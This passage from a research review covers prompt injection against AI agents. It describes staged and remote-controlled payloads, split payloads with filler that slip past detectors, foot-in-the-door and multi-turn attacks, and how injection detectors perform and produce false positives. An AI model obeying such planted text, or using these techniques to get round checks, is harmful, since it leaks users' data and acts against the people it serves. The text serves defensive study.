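WebTrap's texts stay the same once the attacker has planted them. An attacker who keeps the harmful text on their own server can rewrite it at any time. The page can be harmless during a review and malicious a week later, or the attacker can use it to give the agent new instructions every day.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of remote control in 2023. Their assistant had already accepted a planted instruction to wait for each new user request and then check a certain address for updates. When the user asked for a summary of a website about birds, the assistant first fetched the address, found an order to talk like a pirate, and delivered the summary in a pirate accent. The attack combined a staged payload with a trigger that any new request would set off, which Rehberger later used against Gemini.

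In conventional malware, command and control is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to infected machines. Brodt and colleagues borrow the term, along with the idea of a kill chain, a list of the stages of an attack at which a defender could stop it. They argue that the usual comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because a successful SQL injection mostly affects one database, while a prompt injection can use whatever tools and permissions the application has. They call a prompt that behaves like malware *promptware* and divide such attacks into seven stages. In the older model, human attackers survey a target before they break in, but in a promptware attack the planted prompt makes the model survey its own surroundings after the prompt has entered.

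They then sorted 36 incidents and studies, dated February 2023 to January 2026, by the stages each reached. The counts below are tallies of their entries.

| Stage | What happens | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the context | 36 | A calendar invitation; a ticket read by the coding tool Cursor |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets round a rule or a refusal | 33 | Role-play in Morris II, an email worm |
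| Reconnaissance | The model examines what it can reach | 1 | A 2024 test on an application with a language model inside |
| Persistence | The instruction outlasts one response | 17 | Planted memories in ChatGPT and the coding tool Windsurf |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | 2 | ZombAI, against ChatGPT; Reprompt, against Microsoft Copilot |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or people | 11 | Morris II copying itself into outgoing mail |
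| Action on objective | The attacker gets the result | 36 | Leaked mail and customer records; $47,000 from Freysa, an agent holding cryptocurrency |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages in 2023 to four or five since. The trend is plausible, but the counts are imprecise. They give the number of attacks with at least four stages as 21 in one place and 15 in another, and their entries add up to 22. They also classify some steps that involve no persuasion, such as a tool running automatically, as privilege escalation. Their 2023 entry for Greshake and colleagues records no persistence, remote control or spread, although that paper demonstrates all three on test applications. Part of the growth therefore comes from researchers repeating old ideas on commercial products.

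### What remote control requires

Brodt and colleagues claim that command and control is possible only if the attack has already achieved persistence and the application fetches untrusted data from the internet. ZombAI, which Rehberger demonstrated in October 2024, fits the claim well. A web page led ChatGPT to save a memory that told it to start each conversation by opening the next in a series of GitHub issues and following the instructions there. The memory made the attack persist across conversations, and the issues let the attacker change the instructions.

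Reprompt, from January 2026, only requires the victim to click a link to Copilot whose web address contains the attacker's prompt. Copilot then repeatedly fetches new prompts from the attacker's server. According to Brodt and colleagues, the foothold lasted only for the session, although they define persistence as surviving across sessions. The pirate demonstration didn't need stored memory either, because the instruction to check for updates stayed in the conversation.

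An attacker can control an agent remotely for as long as something keeps bringing it back to content the attacker can edit. Within a session, the conversation history is enough. After the session ends, the instruction to fetch that content has to be in a memory, a saved skill or an outside document that the agent reads again. If an agent reads the same public page every morning and the attacker can edit that page, the attacker doesn't need to store anything in the agent. An attacker who can email the agent can also send new instructions that way.

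Remote control also differs from an ordinary staged payload, which needs only one fetch and no persistence. Clearing an agent's memory would have ended ZombAI but would do nothing against the Einstein attack. Limits on what the agent may fetch could stop both.

Fetching instructions later lets the attacker change them, but it has drawbacks. The server or public page has to stay online, its address gives defenders something to block, and every fetch leaves a trace in the agent's records. An attacker who can make an agent run code can more simply have it run ordinary malware that handles remote control outside the model, as in attacks on Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin. This may explain why only two of the 17 entries with persistence also have remote control through prompts. Researchers also have little reason to build remote control through prompts when a single leak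 is enough to prove their point.

### What does staging defeat?

Staging helps the attacker only if the harmful text arrives by a path that nobody inspects. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a check lets the harmful text through, *a* the chance that it lets the harmless-looking opening through, *f* the chance that the agent then fetches the rest, and *r* the chance that the agent obeys the harmful text once it has read it. The attacker's chances of success are then:

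- one-part injection: *p* × *r*
- staged payload, only the first document inspected: *a* × *f* × *r*
- staged payload, every document inspected: *a* × *f* × *p* × *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that the check lets through one in ten harmful texts (*p* = 0.1) and nine in ten openings (*a* = 0.9), and that the agent fetches the rest half the time (*f* = 0.5). If the check inspects only the first document, staging raises the attacker's chances from 0.1*r* to 0.45*r*. If it inspects everything, staging lowers them to 0.045*r*, because the harmful text faces the same check as before and the attack can also fail in two other ways. The OTora study by Li and colleagues also estimates overall success by multiplying the rates for its two stages, but cautions that the stages may not be independent.

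The calculation assumes that *p* and *r* are the same with and without staging. An attacker who controls the page can improve *p* by testing new wordings against a detector and updating the page whenever one gets through. An earlier page may also improve *r* by preparing the agent to trust a later one. WebTrap relies on this effect, which checking each page separately can't detect.

Liu and colleagues tested inspecting everything by running a filter over every page the agent saw and removing suspicious passages. On long GitLab tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 66.7% to 4.2%, or one case in 24. The agent still started to pursue the attacker's goal in 37.5% or 58.3% of cases, depending on the version of the filter, so some of the planted text was getting through. In the file system, the filter stopped every attack, but the agent didn't finish any of the users' tasks.

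Most systems have several paths by which a later stage can arrive, and a check on incoming documents covers only some of them.

- **Searches.** In the Einstein attack, the opening text can give a keyword in place of a link, so a filter that examines web addresses finds nothing.
- **Pages the assistant reads for itself.** In 2023, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that the model obeyed similar text on a web page.
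- **Web addresses.** Reprompt's opening prompt was part of a link. In HashJack, an attack on AI browsers from 2025, the prompt came after the # sign in an address. Browsers don't send that part to the website, so the site's own records wouldn't show it.
- **The model's own output.** Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat an instruction encoded as a string of letters and digits. The model decoded it and followed it, so the readable instruction never arrived from outside.
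- **Programs.** When an agent downloads and runs malware, the harmful stage is code that the model never has to read.
- **Messages from other agents.** A framework may trust these as readily as the agent's own stored notes.

An operator who says that "all inputs" go through a detector may mean only uploaded files and retrieved documents. To catch a staged payload, the detector has to inspect every tool result, including those the agent requested itself.

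### Use outside research

Public reports of staged attacks come almost entirely from researchers looking for weaknesses. Rehberger built ZombAI, and Varonis Threat Labs, part of a security company, disclosed Reprompt. All 17 entries with persistence in the list by Brodt and colleagues come from academics, independent researchers or security companies. None of them describes a criminal using a stored, conditional or staged payload against a real victim.

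The entry with the clearest financial loss involved no delay. Someone typed messages directly to Freysa until it transferred the money. Brodt and colleagues also mention the theft of cryptocurrency from AIXBT, a trading bot, as an example of what promptware can do. But the headline of one news report they cite attributes the theft to unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard, so it might not have involved a prompt injection.

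This is weak evidence that criminals don't use staged payloads, because the list covers prominent cases and a staged attack is easy to miss. Once the attacker deletes or replaces the second page, an investigator who returns to the original document finds only a link or an odd request to search for a word. The harmful instruction survives only if the operator kept a copy of what the agent's tools returned.

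Planting the first text is also fairly easy. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that people were already putting instructions for chatbots on their personal web pages. An attacker would have little reason to add a second stage while a one-part injection still works, so staged attacks are more likely where operators have begun to inspect the first document.

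## Can an attack be split so that no single piece looks harmful?

Unlike a staged payload, a split payload has no complete harmful text anywhere, because the attacker plants pieces and the agent puts them together.

Suppose a shared folder contains two notes. One defines "the house greeting" as "Good morning from Bristol". The other asks whoever summarises the folder to begin with the house greeting. An agent that obeys both will begin its summary with "Good morning from Bristol", though the first note contains no request and the second doesn't specify the words. The earlier example of "the archive" works the same way, with an outside address in place of the greeting. Splitting hides what the request will make the agent do, but the second note is still visibly a request.

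### Where an attacker can put the pieces

Chatbot users first split requests to get past filters on their own messages. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a study of a global prompt-hacking competition, credits "payload splitting" to work by Kang and colleagues from the same year. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a tweet calling a conference's reviewers evil, but wrote it when the user stored the two halves of the request as variables and asked the model to join them. The study also lists a name for the technique from 2022, so the idea is slightly older.

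The chatbot user wrote every piece in one message, but an outside attacker has to put the pieces where somebody else's agent will read them. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a classification of prompt injections, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) call this a multi-payload attack. They count the inputs the attacker supplies, so a single web page that orders ten actions is still one payload. In their example, a web page tells a coding agent to serve its workspace files from a local web server and then visit a second page. The second page tells the agent to open that server to the internet and send the attacker its address. This attack is also staged, because the first page leads to the second. Unlike this attack, the Einstein attack described earlier had everything harmful in its second text.

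An attacker can put all the pieces in one document. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, gives the example of an attacker who scatters fragments of an instruction across the sections of a CV, which a recruitment assistant then summarises. A check that reads the whole document processes every piece together. The pieces can also arrive in separate tool results, such as two emails, and a check that judges each result separately never processes them together. An attacker can also spread the pieces over several turns or agents, in which case they may not share a context until the attack happens.

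### Two fragments and a cue

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested split payloads on agents that handle email, GitHub repositories and Slack. Each attack has two fragments of the harmful instruction and a cue that tells the agent to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result. Neither fragment may state the whole instruction. The cue may not name the action, target, tool or data, so the same cue could be used in any attack. They put the fragments at two places in a long harmless text and the cue at the end.

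The user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled some of the content the agent read while doing it. Each of the three environments had three tasks, and each task came with nine attack goals, three each for stealing data, damaging someone's reputation and deleting data. That makes 81 pairs of task and goal for each of seven models.

Lee and colleagues tuned the attack text for each pair by repeated trials against the target agent. They used the same search to tune a baseline modelled on the Trojan Hippo attack by Das and colleagues, which gives a complete instruction without filler. They also tested fixed, untuned fragments. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each attack succeeded. The tuned fragments used 8,000 tokens of filler (roughly 6,000 words).

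| Model | Complete instruction, tuned | Fixed fragments | Tuned fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8 | 2.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 3.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9 | 4.9 | 71.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3 | 3.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0 | 13.6 | 91.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5 | 7.4 | 72.8 |
| Mean | 32.8 | 5.1 | 61.4 |

Splitting helped most on models that usually ignored the complete instruction. On Qwen-3.6-27B, the complete instruction succeeded in 8 pairs and the fragments in 58. On GPT-4.1, the difference was a single pair. Another automated attack that used complete instructions did better than the fragments on GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-14B, with success rates of 66.7% and 84.0%. If a model already obeys plain injections, the attacker gains little by splitting them. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted both kinds of attack, though the fragments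 worked on it in seven pairs, all in the email environment.

Averaged over the models, tuned fragments beat complete instructions by 38 percentage points in email and 39 in Slack, but by only 8.5 in GitHub. For stealing data through GitHub, the complete instruction did better, at 66.7% against 55.6% for the fragments. The attack was also easy to notice, since the agents finished the user's task in only 49.4% of cases. The search optimized only for the attacker's goal, so fragments tuned to preserve the user's task as well might be harder to spot.

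### How to read the 61.4%

The search could run the target agent up to 129 times per pair and stopped at the first success. The 61.4% is therefore the share of pairs in which at least one trial worked, not the chance that a finished attack text would work on a victim. If all 129 trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, a chance of less than 1% per trial would produce that figure. The true chance for the final texts is probably much higher, because the search improved them as it went, but Lee and colleagues report repeated searches, not repeated runs of the winning texts.

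The comparison between 61.4% and 32.8% is fair, since the complete instructions had the same number of trials. The comparison with 5.1% is less fair because the fixed fragments had no such search, so some of that gap must come from the extra attempts.

The language model GPT-4o judged whether each trial had succeeded, using the agent's tool calls and the final state of the accounts. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* had rejected language models for this job as too unreliable, and over many trials even rare false successes would add up. However, fragments without filler went through the same search and the same judge and produced no successes in 324 pairs, which counts against this worry.

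### Why does the filler matter?

That result comes from a test of how fragmentation and filler combine. Lee and colleagues tuned each of four versions of the attack separately, on the four models where splitting had helped most. The averages, in per cent, are:

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0.0 | 75.3 |

The 75.3% is higher than the seven-model average because of how the models were chosen. Even so, adding filler did not make a complete instruction more effective, and fragments had no effect without filler.

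Lee and colleagues don't explain why the attack needs both fragments and filler. They built on earlier work with long documents, in which models sometimes complied with a harmful request they had to assemble but refused the same request stated directly. If having to assemble the request were enough, at least a few attacks should have succeeded without filler, because the fragments are just as incomplete when they are next to each other. A short message with two labelled fragments and an order to combine them may look stranger than a plain request, whereas the same lines in a long document could pass for part of a procedure. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

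The document doesn't have to be very long. Across all seven models, the attack succeeded in 54.1% of pairs with 2,000 tokens of filler, which is about three pages, and in 60.8% with 16,000. Slack was the only environment where the success rate kept rising with more filler, from 40.2% at the shortest length to 60.3% at the longest.

### Was every piece really incomplete?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the attacks on the same four models depended on the fragments. They replaced one or both fragments in successful texts with neutral filler of equal length and ran each altered text three times. The cue alone never worked. With the cue and one fragment, success rates ranged from 0.0% to 29.3%, depending on the model and environment.

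The highest rate was for Gemma-4-31B in email, where the agent carried out the attack in more than a quarter of runs without seeing the first fragment. Either the remaining fragment revealed more than the rules allowed, or the agent guessed the rest from its surroundings. Lee and colleagues put the rules in the prompts of the language models that drafted the fragments, and those models could break them. Most of the other rates were below 10%, so the attacks usually needed both fragments. Without figures for the unaltered texts under the same three runs, it is hard to tell how much each fragment contributed.

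### Pieces in separate tool results

In the tests so far, one retrieved document contained both fragments and the cue. The attack is harder to defend against when the two fragments arrive in separate tool results. Lee and colleagues tested this case with three changes that made the attack easier. They repeated each fragment three times, opened the first result with a short text encouraging the agent to remember related information, and put the cue in the last result. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for two total lengths of filler.

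| Model | One document, 8,000 tokens | Separate results, 8,000 tokens | Separate results, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 71.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 61.7 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.4 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 72.8 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| Mean | 61.4 | 40.7 | 47.6 |

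The average covers large differences between models. Qwen-3.6-27B combined fragments within a document in most pairs but almost never across tool results, while Ministral-3-14B combined them more often when they were in separate results. Some of the change may come from the repetition and the opening text. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed at 0.0% at both lengths, but with 81 pairs its true rate could be as high as about 4%.

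An attacker outside the laboratory would have less control. The agent would have to open all the results, and read them in the right order for the opening text and the cue to make sense. Lee and colleagues cite a more plausible setting from a 2026 attack called Context Stitching, which places the pieces in several entries of a security log that a model analyses together.

### What the attacker still had to know and show

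The attacker in *Divide and Inject* can't change the user's request, but the search for attack texts used that exact request, so each text it selected is tuned to one task, one goal and one agent. Unlike Das and colleagues, Lee and colleagues did not test their tuned texts on cases kept out of the search, so their results don't show whether a split payload would still work if the request were worded differently. The attacker also needs a copy of the target to practise on. A copy is easy to get for an open model or a coding tool that anyone can install, and harder for a company's own assistant with unknown instructions.

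The cue is the hardest part of the attack to disguise. It can hide the goal, but it has to tell the agent to combine certain passages and act on them, clearly enough that the agent treats this as a task. A detector trained to recognise instructions addressed to an agent might therefore catch the cue, even if the fragments look harmless. Lee and colleagues report no tests of their attacks against a detector, and they leave tests against stronger defences to future work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that one widely used detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, would catch the cue. It reports that Prompt Guard 2 gave harmlessly worded injections scores of 0.05 or less out of 1.

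The choice of models also limits the result. Four of the seven are open models with 14 to 31 billion parameters, and none is a Claude or Gemini model. The newest OpenAI model tested was also the most resistant, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### A key in the query and a template in another agent

Some systems resemble Gemini's, with a client agent as the orchestrator. It splits the user's request into segments and sends each to a specialist, such as an agent for flights or one for account questions. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, ACL 2026) describes an attack split across such a system. One part is a key, a short string in the user's request. The other is a template, hidden text that an attacker has added to the standing instructions of one specialist, perhaps one that an outside company supplies. The attack is meant to activate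 only if the segment with the key reaches the compromised specialist.

In their simulation, the chance that a segment *s* goes to the compromised agent is

Pr(compromised | s) = min(1, α·A(s) + ρ·A(s)·K(s))

where A(s) is 1 if the segment concerns the user's account and 0 otherwise, and K(s) is 1 if it contains the key. The number α is the system's ordinary tendency to send account questions to that agent, and ρ is the extra pull of the key. The attack succeeds with roughly the probability that the segment arrives multiplied by the probability that the template works once it does.

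Arif and colleagues tuned the position of the key, the position of the template and the value of ρ. On three small open models, this raised the average success rate from 23–33% to 60–65%. On GPT-5-mini, the rate rose with ρ alone, from 22% at ρ = 0 to 51% at 0.4 and 73% at 0.8.

These increases largely reflect the simulator. Arif and colleagues' threat model does not let the attacker change how the system routes requests, yet their search chooses ρ as if the attacker had set it. They interpret ρ as real routers' sensitivity to particular wording, but a real attacker would have to find wording with that effect, and the router might have no such sensitivity. They acknowledge that their routing model is abstract and present the results as evidence of a class of weakness, not of a flaw in any deployed router.

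The template sometimes activated without the key. After tuning, it still did so in 40% of runs on Gemma-2B and 50% on Mistral-7B in at least one arrangement of agents, although the paper describes false activations as near zero. Activation meant only that the compromised agent printed a reserved marker, so the experiment did not measure harmful actions.

Two common safeguards modestly reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5-mini at ρ = 0.8. Restricting agents to approved tools lowered it from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only its own segment lowered it to 58%. Neither result is surprising, because an agent doesn't need a tool to print a marker, and the second safeguard still gives the compromised agent the segment with the key. Detectors that inspected single messages did much worse once Arif and colleagues had tuned the attack.

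The attacker in this study also controls the user's request, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to plant an email. If the user is a victim, the key has to be something they would type anyway. The template would then amount to a conditional injection triggered by a phrase like "thanks", placed in another agent's instructions instead of in an email.

### A harmless request first

An attacker can also lead an agent towards a harmful action in steps. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested this on ReAct agents, which write out a thought before each tool call. They named the attack "foot-in-the-door" after the psychological finding that people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a website. The agent reads a GitHub issue in which the attacker first asks it to do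 a simple sum and then asks for the administrator's credentials.

The experiment tested 510 harmful requests on four models, with another model simulating the tools. Adding a harmless request that used one of the agent's own tools raised the average attack success rate from 41.9% to 76.4%. For GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the four, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.1%. Both increased rates are averages over eight harmless tools, and a calculator worked better than most. Even a harmless request for a tool the agent didn't have raised the average to 47.0%.

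The position of the harmless request in the text mattered more than when the agent carried it out. Placing it before the harmful request added 13.1 points, while having the agent carry it out first added 4.6. Nakash and colleagues suggest that an agent judges whether a request is safe while it writes its thought, and seldom reconsiders once an action is in the plan. To test this, they wrote the harmful plan directly into the agent's thought, and the agent carried it out 87.8% of the time on average. This fits their explanation, though an outside attacker couldn't write into the agent's thought.

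The foot-in-the-door attack puts the complete harmful request in one document, so it is not a split payload. But it shows that complying with one request can make a model more likely to comply with a later one, at least for models from 2024. An attacker might put the harmless request in one email and the harmful one in another, but Nakash and colleagues didn't test that. WebTrap, from the previous section, is closer to a split payload because its harmless first request and its harmful ones are on separate pages.

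### Spreading a request over the user's turns

In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a browser, a terminal, files, databases or the Notion workspace, and had a language model rewrite each one so that the harm was spread over two to seven user messages, 3.19 on average. For instance, a request to delete everything on a disk becomes a request to list the directories, followed by a request to go through the list and delete each one.

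All six models completed more of the harmful tasks in multi-turn form. The average increase was 16 points, ranging from 8.8 on DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Among the multi-turn rates the paper highlights, GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 51%, and DeepSeek-v3.2 the highest, at 88.6%. GPT-4.1 judged the outcomes and agreed with human raters 93.5% of the time.

Splitting accounts for less of this than one would expect from the headline. The rewriting model left the harmful command intact in 69.6% of the tasks, hiding it behind an alias or inside a file, and broke the task into parts in only 30.4%. Hidden commands succeeded in 70% to 72% of cases and divided ones in 68% to 74%, depending on whether the attack worked through files or through the state of the system.

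Longer conversations also made the attacks more successful. On 70 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Li, Yu and colleagues lengthened the conversations by either dividing the harmful task into smaller pieces or inserting unrelated errands between the original messages. Dividing the task raised the success rate more. The errands resemble the filler in *Divide and Inject*, except that they separate a user's messages rather than pieces of a document.

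The user is the attacker in this benchmark, so it measures whether the agent recognises the combined effect of the user's orders, not prompt injection. An outsider would have to get each piece into something the agent reads, at the right time and among the victim's genuine requests. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares two benchmarks that illustrate the difference. In the benchmark by Li, Yu and colleagues, every user turn advances the attack. In ASEval, which plants instructions in otherwise harmless runs, an attacker supplies on average 1.8 of the 6.7 messages and tool results that the agent receives. With so few openings, an outsider would have to fit the whole attack into one or two pieces, and the agent would be working on the user's real task in between.

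## How much can a check on incoming content still catch?

An attacker who splits or stages a payload can keep the full harmful text out of any single document, but a plain conditional injection, such as the "thanks" email, arrives complete. Researchers still disagree about how useful it is to check such an injection on arrival.

### Two views of the verdict at entry

On one view, a check on incoming content can't account for harm that depends on later events. Chang and colleagues' classification of prompt injections gives good reasons for this view, though they don't reject such checks. They describe a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is only content to report if the user asks for a summary, but it is a genuine order if the user has told the agent to do whatever the document says.

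A check that receives the user's request along with the document can tell these cases apart, but only for the current turn. The user may ask for a summary now and, ten minutes later, tell the agent to follow the document's instructions. If following them would be harmful or wanted depending on what the user does next, the check will be wrong in one of the two cases, because it gives the same verdict in both.

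Conditional wording also defeats checks that test incoming text on a model. Some defences give a model the text together with a task whose answer the defender already knows, and treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model has followed instructions in the text. Chang and colleagues point out that a conditional injection stays inactive if the test doesn't meet its condition. The model then gives the expected answer and the text passes.

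Szczepaniak and colleagues argue instead for checking content at entry, before the planted instruction joins the conversation history that the model trusts. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, similarly supports screening text before the model reads it, because "tool gating alone is too late". Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute existing detectors' failures to missing training examples. They expect conditional wording to help a trained detector, because it makes the planted sentence longer and gives it a distinctive grammar.

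One of their results supports this more than they acknowledge. They tested the PIGuard detector as released, and at its default setting it caught 47.1% of conditional injections but only 24.0% of immediate ones. Another detector, PIShield, caught 77.9% of each type. These figures are consistent with the idea that a condition is a recognisable sign of an injection, but not with the claim by Szczepaniak and colleagues that conditional wording gets past defences more often at every layer, including detectors.

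The two views are partly about different questions. Nobody can tell from an email whether the user will later say "thanks", or whether the user will want the mail forwarded by then. A detector can still check whether the email contains an instruction addressed to the agent, and an operator can block all such text. This also blocks legitimate instructions, so the false-positive rate matters as much as the share of attacks caught.

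### Three detectors and two rankings

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three released detectors. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard classify the text directly, and PIGuard's developers designed it to avoid flagging harmless text that contains suspicious words. PIShield passes the text through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activations.

For the first test, Szczepaniak and colleagues originally used bare injections as the positive examples. These were about 20 words long and the harmless documents about 120, so a detector could score well by judging length alone. The revised test used 3,998 harmless documents and 1,870 documents with a conditional injection in the middle. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless documents.

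The second test used the tool results that an undefended Llama-3.3-70B agent had received in AgentDojo. The researchers ran the detectors on the logs only after the episodes had ended, and counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged any tool result in that episode. This rule counts an attack as stopped even if the detector flagged only a harmless result, but with about two results per episode and a 1% false-positive rate, that can't have changed the figures much.

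The table shows both tests, in per cent, for the released detectors and for versions retrained on conditional injections.

| Detector | Caught in documents, as released | Caught in documents, retrained | Attacks still succeeding, as released | Attacks still succeeding, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7 | 87.8 | 22.7 | 7.5 |
| PIGuard | 40.5 | 89.5 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
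| PIShield | 13.4 | 99.2 | 9.7 | 29.2 |

As released, PIShield was the worst detector on documents and by far the best on agent traffic. An operator who chose a detector based on the document test would install Prompt Guard 2 and stop about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whereas PIShield would have stopped more than 70%.

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the reversal to the change of input, from chat-like documents of about 300 characters to tool results that are typically twice as long and written as structured data. Their appendix suggests a more specific reason. At its default threshold, the released PIShield flagged 97.6% of harmless texts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for chatbots, and none from Wikipedia, so it was detecting instructions, whoever they were for. Half the sources of harmless text in the document test were chat datasets full of instructions.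 To keep false alarms at 1% on that mixture, PIShield needs a threshold so high that few attacks reach it. Bank transactions and lists of emails contain fewer instructions, so a lower threshold is enough there. On agent traffic, PIShield caught 56.6% of the tool results that contained an injection, compared with 17.6% for Prompt Guard 2 and 1.2% for PIGuard.

The threshold also matters within a single test. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.95, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen injected document above a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. But at its default threshold, it flagged only 16.5% of the conditional injections. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them all would also have flagged 46.0% of the harmless documents. For PIGuard and PIShield, that figure was above 90%.

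### What retraining changed

Szczepaniak and colleagues then retrained each detector on about 32,000 documents. Half were harmless, and the other half contained equal numbers of conditional and immediate injections. On agent traffic, the share of attacks that got past Prompt Guard 2 fell to 7.5%, which is 78% lower than the undefended rate, and the share that got past PIGuard fell to 8.1%. Neither detector's design had changed, so for these two the earlier failures came mainly from the training data.

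The retrained PIShield caught 99.2% of injections in documents but did worse than the original on agent traffic. The researchers had retrained its classifier on texts cut to 256 tokens and then applied it to texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and they advise readers to disregard the result.

Detectors that caught more malicious tool results didn't always stop more attacks. The retrained PIGuard flagged 80.9% of malicious results and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 58.6%, but slightly fewer attacks got past Prompt Guard 2. Many injections would have failed without a detector, so flagging a result only stops an attack if that result would have led to a harmful call.

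Training also made both text classifiers prone to flagging harmless Wikipedia texts. At the default threshold, the retrained Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of them and PIGuard 39.2%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 3% of harmless texts from any other source. The problem grew during training. After one pass through the data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless Wikipedia texts but caught only 32.8% of the conditional injections hidden in Wikipedia texts. After three passes it caught 76.4%. Averaging over all sources hides the problem and makes the final version look slightly better. Blocking two in five encyclopaedia articles would be unacceptable for an assistant that answers questions from the web. The refitted PIShield flagged only 0.3% of the Wikipedia texts, and Szczepaniak and colleagues suspect that its classifier, with about 4,000 adjustable numbers, is too small to learn the shortcut that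 misled the other two.

The training and test injections also came from the same generator. The researchers removed conditional injections from the test if their payloads overlapped with the training set. Every immediate payload in the test had also appeared in training, so they report no detection rate for immediate injections after retraining. On agent traffic, 12.9% of immediate injections still succeeded against Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% against PIGuard, while none succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to ignore injections. Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of defence because each is weakest where the other is strong.

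### DeFuse at two settings

Szczepaniak and colleagues also built their own detector, DeFuse. It splits a document into overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the previous one. It converts each window into numbers that represent its words, scores it with a simple linear classifier and gives the document the highest window score. DeFuse takes 1.16 milliseconds per document on a laptop, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2 and 139 for PIShield, so an operator could run it on everything the agent reads. On documents, it had an AUC of 0.9994 and caught 99.6% of conditional injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

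In the study's headline result for DeFuse, 3.0% of attacks still succeeded on agent traffic, compared with 7.5% and 8.1% for the retrained classifiers. These rates aren't directly comparable, because DeFuse was allowed to flag 5% of harmless tool results and the classifiers only 1%.

| Version of DeFuse | Harmless tool results flagged | Attacks still succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on conditional and immediate injections, looser threshold | 5% | 3.0% |
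| The same detector, threshold aimed at 1% | 0.10% | 25.8% |
| Trained on conditional injections only, threshold aimed at 1% | 0.35% | 12.6% |

DeFuse can't run at a 1% false-positive rate because it gives 4.5% of harmless tool results a score of at least 0.9999, almost the maximum. A threshold either lets all of these through or flags nearly all of them. Aiming for 1% therefore set the threshold so high that DeFuse flagged only one harmless result in a thousand and missed most of the attacks. The 25.8% understates what DeFuse could do at a true 1%, and the 3.0% comes from a looser false-positive limit than the other detectors had. The published figures don't show which detector would do best at the same false-positive rate.

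The difference between a 1% and a 5% false-alarm rate is large for an agent that reads many things. Suppose an agent receives 20 harmless tool results during a task and false alarms are independent. At 1% per result, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. At 5% it is 64%, so most tasks of that size would involve a blocked result. The researchers applied the detectors to a log and never measured whether a guarded agent still finished its work, so their scores don't show the consequences of these false alarms.

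### Why long documents set off false alarms

The same arithmetic applies inside a document. DeFuse flags a document if any of its windows scores above the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a harmless window does so, and *N* the number of windows. If windows are independent, all of them stay below the threshold with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the false-positive rate for the document is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

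A 100-word email has (100 − 15)/5 + 1 = 18 windows. With *p* = 0.01, about 17% of harmless emails of that length would set off the detector. A document of about 2,000 words can have 402 windows, which would raise the rate to 98%.

To hold the document rate at a chosen level α, set the expression equal to α and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*)

For α = 0.05, the detector can raise a false alarm on at most 0.28% of windows, or about one in 350, when a document has 18 windows. With 402 windows the limit is 0.013%, or about one in 7,800, which is 22 times stricter.

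Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so they are not independent. Even so, with a window rate of 2%, the formula comes close to reproducing what Szczepaniak and colleagues measured. They ran DeFuse with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on 500 harmless documents of each length, cut from a public archive of Hillary Clinton's emails.

| Words | Windows | Document rate from the formula, *p* = 2% | Measured document rate | Window rate needed for a 5% document rate |
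|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 30.5% | 30.6% | 0.285% |
| 250 | 48 | 62.1% | 58.4% | 0.107% |
| 500 | 98 | 86.2% | 85.6% | 0.052% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 0.026% |
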